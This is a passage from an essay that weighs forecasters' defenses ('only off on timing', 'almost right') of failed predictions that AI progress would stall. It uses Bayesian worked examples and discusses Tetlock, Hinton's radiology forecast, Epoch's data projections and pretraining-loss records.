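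The third excuse is just as good as the first, but she began the third round at 43%, not 90%. Forecasters who treat every failure as their first will always think they are at 72%.

These results depend on the numbers, so it is worth changing some of them:

| Case | At the start | After one failure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 72% | 43% | 18% |
| She keeps her first excuse and makes no new forecast, while AI keeps progressing | 90% | 72% | 59% | 47% |
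| Progress has only a 50% chance if the core claim is false | 90% | 81% | 66% | 47% |
| She starts out 99% sure of the core claim | 99% | 97% | 89% | 70% |

The calculation also treats the three failures as independent evidence. If a single surprise caused all three, such as reinforcement learning working better than she expected, they should count for less than three failures, and in the extreme case for no more than one.

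The last row is the most awkward for critics of stubborn forecasters, because it shows that someone who starts nearly certain can be wrong three times running and still correctly conclude, by her own numbers, that the core claim is more likely true than false. Gershman argues that, for beliefs in general, resistance to contrary evidence doesn't prove that a person is irrational, because a perfect reasoner with a strong enough starting belief would resist too.

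But the starting belief needs a justification. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that a theory deserves to be defended after a failure only if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. He compared these successes to money in the bank. Newton's theory had many of them by the 1840s. A forecaster who is 99% sure that AI is near its limits, but can't name a risky prediction based on this belief that came true, hasn't justified that confidence.

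### When rivals saw it coming

Philosophers first did calculations of this kind to explain why scientists often dismiss apparent refutations. In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling (1982) returned to an example from nineteenth-century astronomy. Laplace seemed to have shown that Newton's theory explained why the Moon was gradually speeding up. Adams then found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the theory no longer matched the observations. Astronomers blamed the auxiliary assumption that effects such as tidal friction were too weak to matter.

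Dorling estimated that the typical astronomer was initially 90% confident in Newton's theory and 60% confident in the auxiliary assumption, the same figures as in the example above. He calculated that confidence in the theory should have fallen only to 89.7%, and confidence in the assumption to about 0.3%. When he swapped the starting figures, confidence in the theory still ended much higher, at 56% compared with 7% for the assumption.

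The failed prediction counted so little against Newton's theory because almost none of its rivals did better. Dorling estimated that only about 2% of them, weighted by how plausible astronomers found them, would have led anyone to expect the Moon to speed up in this way.

Marx's theory was in a much worse position because he expected workers' living standards to fall, while most rival theories predicted a long-run rise. Dorling argued that such a failure must severely damage a theory, however ingenious the excuse.

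Forecasts that AI will stall resemble Marx's case more than Newton's, because the main alternative was that AI would keep improving, and people who believed that expected roughly what happened. But most groups underestimated recent progress, as Todd's comparison of forecasts showed. If the sceptic's opponents gave a particular advance no more than a 50% chance, its arrival counts less against the sceptic, by the amount shown in the third row of the table.

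The philosopher Michael Strevens derived a simpler formula in 2001, which Gershman uses. It applies when the failure rules out only one possibility, that the core claim and the auxiliary assumption are both true:

confidence after = confidence before × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − a × confidence before)

Here *a* is how sure the forecaster would be of the auxiliary assumption if the core claim were true. With 90% for the core claim and 60% for the auxiliary assumption, the answer is 78%. This is slightly higher than the 72% above because the formula assumes that the core claim without its auxiliary assumption fits the outcome as well as the rival view does. The formula always lowers the probability of the core claim, and lowers it more if the forecaster was surer of the auxiliary assumption.

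A person who can choose the probabilities after a forecast fails can justify almost any degree of stubbornness. In 2013, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis similarly complained that psychologists could fit Bayesian models of human thought to the data by choosing convenient probabilities. Gershman accepts that this sometimes happens, but replies that once a person's starting probabilities are known, Bayes' rule allows only one result, so anyone can check whether the person reached it, as Tetlock did with his experts.

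Mayo's deeper objection, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, is that the calculation only redistributes what people already believed and doesn't show which hypothesis is at fault. She proposes testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. Even Hartmann, a philosopher who considers Bayesianism a thriving research programme, doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed by Dorling's solution.

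Gershman gives an example from physics of how well this can work. In the 1920s, Ernest Rutherford's laboratory and Hans Pettersson's disagreed about whether an experiment produced charged particles. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen, and Rutherford's didn't. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick then had Pettersson's assistants watch the screen under conditions where no particles could appear, and they reported just as many flashes. This settled the dispute without anyone estimating a probability.

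### Four tests

Most people who forecast AI progress don't publish probabilities, and few of their excuses get a test as clean as Chadwick's. But the arguments above suggest four questions that anyone can put to a defense:

- Was the excuse available in the original text? In the worked example the forecaster was only 60% sure that nobody would find a better method. Had she been 95% sure, one failure would have cut her confidence in the core claim to 45% instead of 72%. After a miss it is tempting to remember having had doubts, and a caveat published with the forecast is good evidence that they were real. Nobody can list every assumption in advance, though, so a missing caveat doesn't make the excuse false. It means that the excuse needs independent support.
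- Does the forecaster lose some confidence? Without numbers, one has to look for a milder claim, a more cautious tone or a plain admission. The example called for a drop from 90% to 72%, which should be noticeable. Someone who revised like Tetlock's average hedgehog would have stopped at about 87%. Earlier failures count here too, including ones that already have an excuse.
- Would the forecaster allow rivals the same excuse? How much a failure should cost depends on the evidence, and not on who made the forecast. If "these things take time" is a good answer from a sceptic, it can be a good answer from an enthusiast.
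- Does the revised claim risk a new failure? The table shows why a forecaster might prefer to keep quiet: after three rounds she is at 47% if she makes no new forecasts and at 18% if she makes them and they fail. But a new forecast can also succeed. If she had forecast a stall again after her first failure, and it had come, her confidence would have risen from 72% to 91%.

A defense can pass all four tests and still be mistaken. Le Verrier's proposal of Vulcan was a fair defense of Newton, although Vulcan doesn't exist. He made it openly, relied on a method that had just worked, and gave astronomers a way to prove him wrong.

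### Hinton and the radiologists

People can easily apply a standard only to the side they disagree with. In a well-known experiment that Gershman discusses, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of what they already thought. Gershman allows that this could be rational if each group had reason to suspect biased research. To be fair, though, a reader would have to be just as suspicious of a study with the opposite result.

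People who expected AI to advance quickly have also made forecasts that failed, and have defended them in familiar ways. For example, in remarks that Kawthalkar's *Should I have become a radiologist?* dates to November 24, 2016, the machine learning researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He then added, as quoted in The New Republic, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

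Kawthalkar, then a third-year trainee in radiology, ignored the advice. Some others took it seriously, and the author of the New Republic article knew a few people who had chosen different careers because of such predictions. In May 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% in ten years, and that there was still a large shortage. (Not every shortage is relevant. In November, Patrick O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, marked the tenth anniversary with the news that the San Francisco Bay Area was short of 600 imaging technicians. Technicians operate the scanners, whereas Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the scans.)

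Hinton defended his forecast to the *New York Times* in May 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong on timing but not direction. This combines the timing defense with a changed-question defense, the claim that the forecast, properly read, was about something else.

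The original text supports part of this. Hinton did mention ten years, so in 2022 he could fairly have asked for more time, though those ten years have now passed too. His words give less support for the restriction to image analysis. The Decoder reports that he argued deep learning would win because it would have more experience, which does sound like an argument about reading scans. But stopping the training of radiologists makes sense only if AI will take over most of their work, which also includes advising other doctors and carrying out procedures.

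The narrower claim has done much better than the one he made. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a Mayo Clinic radiologist whose AI tool saved her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. In September 2026, two months before the ten years were up, the Chinese news article *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (新智元, 2026) reported that the journal *Science* had published work on an expert-level AI for medical images in general. The title begins "Hinton was wrong!", yet the article contains some of the best evidence for his revised position. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Hinton had said that AI would do better than radiologists, and an expert-level AI would only match them.

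Hinton also retreated from telling hospitals to stop training radiologists. He now expects a combination of AI and radiologists to interpret most medical images, with AI making radiologists more efficient and accurate. This forecast is much safer, because doctors at places like the Mayo Clinic were already working that way when he made it.

Sceptics and enthusiasts should both judge Hinton's excuses by the same standard they apply when sceptics say that their own forecasts of a stall were merely early or too broadly worded. The New Republic article treated both sides alike, criticizing Hinton's forecast and the predictions of AI sceptics for missing how AI was changing radiology.

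The same standard can lead to different verdicts, however. Hinton says he was right about the direction, which we can check. AI became much better at analyzing images, as he expected, but the number of radiologists rose. His defense therefore works for image analysis but fails for his advice about training radiologists. A sceptic who claims to have been right about the direction of AI progress has to show that progress slowed.

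## Is "I was only off on timing" a fair reply?

"I was only off on timing" is a fair reply if the event can still happen as the forecaster described it and the missed date has made the forecaster appropriately less confident. The more certain they were of the date, the more confidence they should lose. The reply is never fair for a claim that something has already happened.

The best argument for the timing defense is that people can know a limit exists without knowing when they will reach it. When Fidel Castro fell seriously ill in 2006, many people expected him to die within months. He lived for another ten years, which showed only that they were wrong about the date. Some of the inputs to AI progress have limits too. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; rewritten in 2024) estimates that the datasets used to train language models had been growing about 2.4-fold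 a year, while the amount of text on the web grew by at most 10% a year. At those rates, the datasets must eventually catch up with the web. A forecaster who notices this is right about the limit, even if they get the year wrong.

### Early, or wrong?

Ed Zitron's defenders use the timing defense. Luu quotes a friend who was amazed at how many people were writing "Zitron isn't wrong, he's just early!" in discussions of Zitron's claim that models had not improved between 2023 and 2026.

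The reply can't rescue that claim, because only a statement about the future can be early. If AI progress stops in 2027, models will still have improved in 2024 and 2025. The friend guessed that these defenders must expect everyone to discover one day that the models of 2026 are no better than those of 2024. Some people do believe this already. A fair share of the readers who wrote to tell Luu that the audit was wrong said that models hadn't improved since 2023 or 2024. If so, Zitron wasn't early at all, but right on time. (They weren't right. To take a small example, Luu had ChatGPT and Claude check the audit for errors and found the results halfway decent, whereas a year earlier such checks had been nearly useless.)

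The timing defense is more plausible for Zitron's forecasts about the future. A crash in AI shares in 2027 would be roughly the event he predicted for the second quarter of 2026. But he also predicted that performance would stay capped at 2024 levels. If models stop improving in 2028, they will stop far above that level, so he would have been wrong about more than the timing.

Optimists about technology use the timing defense at least as freely. Luu found that even futurists who had been wrong about nearly everything could say that a quarter of their predictions had come true but taken two to twenty times longer than expected. Many then treated this as having been right. At twenty times longer, an invention promised in five years would take a century. In 2001, Ray Kurzweil predicted unlimited lifespans by 2011. Luu compares Zitron to Kurzweil because when either kind of forecast fails, the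 forecaster can make a similar one with a later date.

### Fifty years of being early

Luu looked at the career of the biologist Paul Ehrlich to find out how long someone can keep this up. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich wrote that India couldn't possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980. On the first Earth Day, in 1970, he warned that all important animal life in the sea would be extinct in ten years. The next year he said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. None of these predictions came true. India's food production rose steeply during the Green Revolution, and in the following decades the average Indian ate more even as the population doubled.

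Luu had expected Ehrlich to argue either that his warnings had prompted the actions that averted the crisis or that the world had been lucky. Instead, Ehrlich mostly kept the forecast and moved the date. Ehrlich, who died in 2026, published *The Population Explosion* in 1990, said in 2015 that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today", and was still warning of a crisis in the 2020s.

Ehrlich was right that the Earth can't feed an unlimited number of people, which is probably why he could defend his core claim for so long. But hardly anyone disputes that part. His forecasts were news because he said the limit was only a few years away, and he was wrong about that. Sceptics about AI can retreat in the same way, from "progress is about to stop" to "progress can't go on like this forever", which most enthusiasts would agree with.

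When someone reminded Ehrlich about England, he admitted he would have lost the bet, which is a good answer. He added that England was having all kinds of problems, just like everybody else.

### What a missed date should cost

The more probability a forecaster put on a stall by a given date, the more confidence they should lose when that date passes without one. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI progress will stall within two years, and another gives an 80% chance that it will stall within ten. Each assumes the same chance every year, about 55% for the first and 15% for the second. Each also starts at even odds between this view and a rival view that no stall will come in the period.

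Two years pass and AI keeps improving. The rival view made that certain. The first forecaster's view gave it a 20% chance, so her confidence should fall from 50% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1), or about 17%. The second forecaster's view gave it a 72% chance, so his should fall only to 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 1), or about 42%. If progress continues, their confidence should go on falling like this:

| Years of continued progress | "80% within two years" | "80% within ten years" |
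|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 31% | 46% |
| 2 | 17% | 42% |
| 5 | 2% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 17% |

After two years, the second forecaster has little to defend, because most of his ten years remain. The first can say the stall may still come, but by her own numbers, her view has only a one in six chance of being right.

She also can't repeat her old forecast. Her view still implies an 80% chance of a stall in the next two years, but she now has only 17% confidence in that view, so her overall forecast should be about 13%. The second forecaster's should be about 12%. Their forecasts for the first two years were 40% and 14%, so the evidence has brought them much closer together. A person who misses and then announces another 80% chance within two years is ignoring the evidence from the miss.

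How much each missed date counts against the forecast depends on the assumption that a stall is equally likely every year. If a stall becomes more likely as some limit gets closer, early misses should count less and later ones more.

### When false alarms don't count

Scott Alexander's 2024 essay *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the best-known case for forgiving early misses. He imagines a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and nothing happens. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 mg and then 500 mg, and is wrong both times. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies.

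Alexander concludes that someone who says an inevitable event may happen now hasn't made a failed prediction if it doesn't. In his example from the war in Ukraine, one theory gives a 2% chance that Vladimir Putin will use a nuclear weapon each time the United States sends Ukraine a new kind of weapon, and another theory gives no chance. Someone who initially considers the two theories equally likely should lower their confidence in the first only from 50% to 48.5% after three new weapons without a nuclear strike. Alexander himself had given too much weight to earlier false alarms. He dismissed the 2024 claims that Joe Biden had dementia because earlier claims had proved wrong, although he estimates that a man of Biden's age has about a 4% chance of developing it each year.

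He illustrates a limit of the argument with a character called Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. A drug must become toxic at some dose, but nothing makes the chance of dictatorship rise with each election until it reaches certainty. How much a listener should discount Penny's later warnings also depends on the probability she gives. If she says 90% each time, a listener who gives her an even chance of being right should cut their own estimate from 45% to 0.09% after three uneventful Republican terms. If she says 2%, they should hardly change it.

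Alexander was defending people who warn that AI will become dangerous, but his argument applies equally to people who say it will stall. The growth of datasets and computing power must slow at some point, so a sceptic who gave a 5% chance of a stall each year should lose little confidence after five years without one. Public sceptics have rarely been that modest. "Generative AI may be near a limit" is like the doctor's warning, but Zitron's forecasts were closer to Penny's. Likewise, someone who was 80% sure that AI would cause a catastrophe within two years, and was wrong, should lose as much confidence as the first forecaster in the table.

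The doctor can also be right to warn against a drug that will probably prove safe, because a small chance of death is a good reason not to take it. Most stall forecasts lack this justification. An investor in data centers might value a similar warning about a stall, but when a commentator tells the public that AI has peaked, the claim is useful only if it's true.

One reader objected in the comments at Astral Codex Ten that some of the essay's examples assume what is in dispute. Everybody dies, but it isn't obvious that Putin would ever respond to new weapons by using nuclear ones. This objection also applies to stall forecasts. Growth in training text has to slow, but AI capabilities don't have to level off when it does, because developers may find other ways to improve their models.

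Satya Benson, another reader, asked when people who wrongly believe that something is inevitable should give up. One answer was to set a deadline. Suppose someone is 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days and thinks each day equally likely. After 500 days without it, they should still be 98% sure, but after 990 days only about 50% sure. A reasonable person can therefore stay confident for a long time and then have to change their mind quickly, but they never have to if they set no deadline.

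A reply that appears to be Alexander's said that if Castro reached 110, that should barely make anyone think he was immortal, but if he reached 150, it should. That reasoning works because there are tables of how long people live, but there is no such table for AI. A reader who raised this problem learned that it's hard even to decide whether to measure progress towards the limit by time, computing power or training data.

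The most useful objection for judging stall forecasts is that most old people who die in a given year were already ill, so those in average health are much less likely to die than mortality tables suggest. If a stall also comes on gradually, we can check whether progress is slowing, as well as whether it has stopped.

The check became much easier for pretraining in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of its models' errors in predicting text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used this record to calculate METR's figure of a sevenfold speed-up since early 2026. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released a similar record for Anthropic, which also shows the error falling.

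This counts against the claim that a pretraining stall is imminent, but less than it seems to. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent pace is partly catch-up and may not last. People who said in 2024 that pretraining was in trouble would also have been right about OpenAI at the time, so they would not need to argue that they were only off on timing.

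### Running out of text

The research group Epoch AI has revised a missed date more openly than most. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (November 2022) projected that AI developers would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. They made one projection from the past growth of datasets and another from the computing power likely to be available. Both had medians in 2024.

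The paper called its own assumptions unrealistic, because its projections extended existing trends without major improvements in how efficiently models use data. It put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at only about 20%, based on a poll of some of Epoch's staff. Anyone who cited the paper as a forecast that AI would stall by 2026 left out these qualifications.

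In June 2024, Epoch AI published a new estimate, with a median of 2028 and an 80% chance that the date would fall between 2026 and 2032. It set the new date beside the old one and gave two reasons for the change:

- The first estimate had assumed that high-quality data was about half web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated text. Since the web is much bigger, this multiplied the stock by about five.
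- Other experiments found that models could train on the same text several times without much loss. This multiplied the effective stock by another two to five.

Both reasons came from other researchers' experiments, so they weren't just excuses for the miss. The 2024 forecast was also less confident. Its 80% interval was six years wide, while the 90% interval for each 2022 projection was about two years wide.

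The revision moved the date by only four years, but it raised the estimate of usable text from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion. (A token is a piece of text, on average about 0.8 of an English word.) The two changes are consistent because datasets that grow 2.4-fold a year grow thirtyfold in just under four years. When something is growing exponentially, saying "I was only four years early" can make a thirtyfold error about how far it could go sound small.

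Epoch's researchers kept their core claim, and one of them, Tamay Besiroglu, told Fortune (2024) that there was still "a serious bottleneck". But they did not expect AI to stop improving when the text ran out. Developers could keep making models bigger without adding data, and Epoch thought this could be worth up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before the gains levelled off. Progress beyond 2030 would need new techniques, such as training on AI-written text, and Epoch expected some of these to succeed.

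By late 2026 the new forecast had neither failed nor come true, because its interval had just begun. In October, *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, still gave 2026–2032 as the period in which good public text would run out. The shortage may arrive sooner in some languages than in others. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that only 1.3% of the world's web content is in Chinese and that Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028.

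The estimated stock is large compared with what a leading model needed a few years ago. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's training took about 5 × 10^25 operations. By their formula, the most efficient training run of that size needs about 13 trillion tokens, or 4% of the stock. The text needed grows with the square root of computing power, so a run with a hundred times the computing power would need ten times as much text, still less than half of the stock. Developers often use more text than the formula gives to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, which brings the limit closer.

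### When the defense is fair

A forecaster who claims to have been wrong only about timing should be able to name an event that could still happen and would match the original forecast, including the level at which progress was supposed to stop. Zitron's forecast of a bubble meets this condition, but his claim that models had already stopped improving doesn't.

The original forecast should also have left room for a later date. A forecast of "80% within ten years" still leaves plenty of room after two years, and so does a warning that gave each year a small chance. Someone who was nearly sure of a date can honestly use this defense only if they also become much less confident, and they should lower their confidence further if they use it a second or third time.

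The delay should have a reason that people can check, as Epoch's did. "These things take time" could be said of any missed forecast. If the predicted event ought to produce signs, the forecaster should be able to show some.

Finally, the forecaster needs to say when they would give up the forecast, whether at a date or at some other threshold. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues also tied theirs to computing power: if developers balance model size and data in the most efficient way, the text should run out when a training run reaches about 5 × 10^28 operations. If a run of that size leaves plenty of text unused, "I was only off on timing" won't be a fair defense, whatever the year.

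## When is "I was almost right" true?

"I was almost right" is true when the predicted event would have happened if not for something the forecaster had no good reason to expect. Most people who said in 2024 that AI progress was about to stall can't claim this. OpenAI's pretraining did nearly stall for about three years, but by the time the best-known reports of a slowdown appeared, the company had already released a model that improved in another way.

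The close-call defense and the changed-conditions defense depend on what prevented the event. Suppose someone predicts in May that a town will run out of water by August, and it doesn't. If a freak storm filled the reservoir in July, the forecaster was almost right. If the town opened a pipeline it had been building for a year, the reservoir may have come just as close to running dry, but the forecaster should have known about the pipeline.

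Whether a forecaster was almost right depends on how close the predicted stagnation came to happening and how predictable the development that prevented it was. People judge closeness badly when their own forecasts are at stake, as the Soviet specialists Tetlock studied did. For AI, there are at least some measurements to check those judgments against.

### The reports of November 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, had fallen short of expectations. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told staff in May that he expected it to be significantly better than the last flagship. Orion beat earlier models, but employees said the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One said it might be no better at coding, though it could cost more to run. Employees and outside researchers blamed a shortage of good text and the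 use of AI-written training data, which was making Orion resemble the older models.

Reuters reported delays and disappointing results at other leading labs too. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. This was big news because he had perhaps done more than anyone to persuade the field that scaling would work. The Obsolete Newsletter, which quotes both reports, points out that he had an interest in saying results had plateaued, because his new company had far less money than its rivals.

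Sutskever wasn't forecasting that AI would stall. He told Reuters that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery," that everyone was looking for the next thing, and that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

There was already a candidate for the right thing. In September, OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The model tended to do better the longer it worked on a problem.

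The Obsolete Newsletter's author predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of models would be a smaller improvement than GPT-4 was. He added that reinforcement learning "may totally work". In November he concluded that the returns from scaling pretraining were flattening, which is a narrower claim than that deep learning had hit a wall. He said o1 might offer a way forward, but worried about the cost, since the preview was six times as expensive as OpenAI's standard model, GPT-4o. He wouldn't bet against further progress, though he expected it to be slower. He was wrong about the pace, but his other claims don't need the defense that he was almost right.

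The comparison with GPT-4 was also a little unfair to Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes an explanation that each full number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase in computing power. GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, which is half a step, because it takes two tenfold increases to make a hundredfold one.

### Did pretraining hit a wall?

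For two years outsiders had to argue about this from leaks, until Pachocki published OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, the average error its models make in predicting text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 50%, the error is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or 0.69. At 60%, the error is 0.51. Averaging these errors over a long text gives the loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better.

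The record covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to it that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the later rate, OpenAI would make as much progress in five and a half months as it had in the previous three and a quarter years.

The years when OpenAI's loss barely fell give considerable support to people who said in 2024 that pretraining was in trouble. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger. A forecaster who had said that OpenAI's loss would fall by less than 0.03 a year through 2025 would have been completely right.

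But a flat line doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against computing power instead of dates, because a chart by date can look flat either because the method has stopped working or because a company has stopped paying for it. GPT-4.5 suggests that spending mattered. When OpenAI trained a much larger model, loss fell, and one person Lockwood quotes described the improvement as predictable. The disappointment was about how small the improvement seemed to users.

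OpenAI has been catching up since early 2026, according to gw, who cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A backlog like that would also suggest a serious problem at OpenAI rather than a limit on what pretraining can do.

The record has weaknesses, starting with its small set of test data. GPT-4o also divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and the chart may not correct for that. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. If Ord is right, the flat and steep parts are equally unreliable, so a sceptic can't cite the flat part and dismiss the steep one.

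### What if reasoning models had failed?

The defense could still be true for AI as a whole. Pretraining at OpenAI was barely improving, so perhaps all AI progress would have stopped without reasoning models.

The best evidence for this comes from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they had roughly the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. For comparison, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which puts o3 at 147, rose by only about 11 points in the eleven months after o3's release. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

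But companies would have behaved differently without reasoning models. Epoch AI found that spending on reasoning training had grown much faster than spending on pretraining. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, reasoning offered comparable gains for a time at a tiny fraction of the cost. The article quotes Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, who wrote that "pre-training isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up". If reasoning had failed, the labs would still have had their chips and their investors' money, and would probably have put more of both into pretraining. Progress might have been slow, and Transformer notes that companies might have needed several sites to work together on one run to train the very largest models. Still, GPT-4.5 suggests that the extra spending would have brought some improvement.

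If AI was about to stall just before reasoning models arrived, progress should have been slowing down. In a late 2026 post in the ongoing thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) observed that the best scores on Epoch's index had risen at a roughly constant rate until the second half of 2024, and then rose about twice as fast. Epoch AI likewise found a speed-up at around that time on three of four measures. Progress on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, followed a single straight line. Epoch suggests that this is because developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks of this kind. If so, the WeirdML trend is a hint that AI progress without that reinforcement learning might have neither sped up nor stalled.

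Anthropic may be an even better comparison. nostalgebraist found that the speed-up of 2024 was confined to OpenAI's models, which then dominated the index. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old rate until a similar doubling in late 2025, which nostalgebraist suspects came from Anthropic's later adoption of large-scale reasoning training. On this reading, Anthropic went about a year without the method that supposedly saved AI from stalling, and its models kept improving. The comparison is imperfect because the data are sparse and Anthropic was already using the new method to some extent, having released a model with a reasoning mode in February 2025. It is still better evidence than historians have for the Soviet coup.

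In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress comes from outside pretraining by studying reasoning models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capabilities rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' models. If it roughly does, better pretraining and later methods each account for a large share of the progress.

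It is hard to separate how much progress came from pretraining and how much from reasoning training, because reasoning training depends on pretraining. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow cites open-source evidence that reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining. Pachocki goes further and argues that the field's various techniques mostly use intelligence that comes from pretraining. If reasoning training works only because pretraining succeeded, it can hardly have rescued AI from a failure of pretraining.

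Progress would probably have been slower without reasoning models, and perhaps a lot slower at OpenAI. A sceptic who forecast a slowdown at OpenAI can reasonably claim to have been almost right. There is much less evidence that AI capabilities in general nearly stopped improving.

### Was the rescue a surprise?

Reasoning models weren't a changed condition for anyone who forecast a stall after September 2024, when OpenAI previewed o1. Newport's article came out eleven months later and discussed post-training at length. He knew about the method but expected smaller gains from it than it produced.

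Forecasters who wrote in early 2024 have a better excuse, since they couldn't have tried o1, but they could have known that AI developers find better methods all the time. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, which is nearly a doubling every year. GPT-4 used millions of times more computing power than their largest runs, so the figures may not hold for big models. The figures also measure many small improvements added together, whereas reasoning was a single large one.

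Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. By outside estimates that is at most about five times what GPT-4 took, yet the Claude models are far more capable. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research. But a forecaster who asked only what would happen if companies made the same models bigger left out the main source of progress.

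How likely a new method should have seemed depends on how often such advances come. If advances as important as reasoning training come at random, once every four years on average, the chance of a two-year period without one is e^(−0.5), or 61%. If they come every two years on average, the chance is 37%. GPT-3 in 2020, the human-feedback training behind ChatGPT in 2022 and o1 in 2024 could support the higher rate, though it's easy to pick such a list afterwards.

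If a stall requires that nobody finds a new method, it can't be more likely than nobody finding one. A forecaster who in early 2024 gave a 40% chance of a stall within two years, and said that it depended on nobody finding a new method, can fairly say that the condition didn't hold. Someone who was nearly certain of a stall can't use this defense, because they must also have been nearly certain that researchers wouldn't find a new method, and the growing difficulty of pretraining was not a reason to believe that.

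### Half marks for a near miss

Some forecasters would like a near miss to improve their score. Tetlock took this request seriously in the sixth chapter of *Expert Political Judgment*, where he rescored his experts' forecasts in ways that answered their complaints:

- Difficulty adjustments allowed for the fact that some experts had faced harder questions than others.
- Value adjustments reduced the penalty for errors in the direction that an expert thought less harmful, which was meant to help those who said they had made the right mistake.
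- Controversy adjustments allowed for disagreement about what had actually happened.
- Fuzzy-set adjustments let an event count as partly having happened, somewhere between 0 and 1, if experts argued that it nearly had or still might.

Collins reports that giving hedgehogs credit for near misses and "right mistakes" never closed their gap with the foxes, even though hedgehogs used these excuses more and so should have benefited most.

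Partial credit can make a big difference to the score of a single forecast. Suppose one person gives an event a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.2, and it doesn't happen. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, so the first forecast was much worse. But if a judge decides the event half-happened and scores it as 0.5, both forecasts are off by 0.3 and have the same squared error of 0.09.

Over many forecasts it is harder to catch up. Imagine ten possible events, four of which happen. A bold forecaster gives each of them 80%, and a cautious forecaster gives each 40%. These are their average squared errors under different rules:

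| How the judge counts the events | Bold forecaster | Cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| As they turned out | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Two of the six that didn't happen count as half | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Four of the six that didn't happen count as half | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| The same, and two of the four that did happen also count as half | 0.19 | 0.11 |

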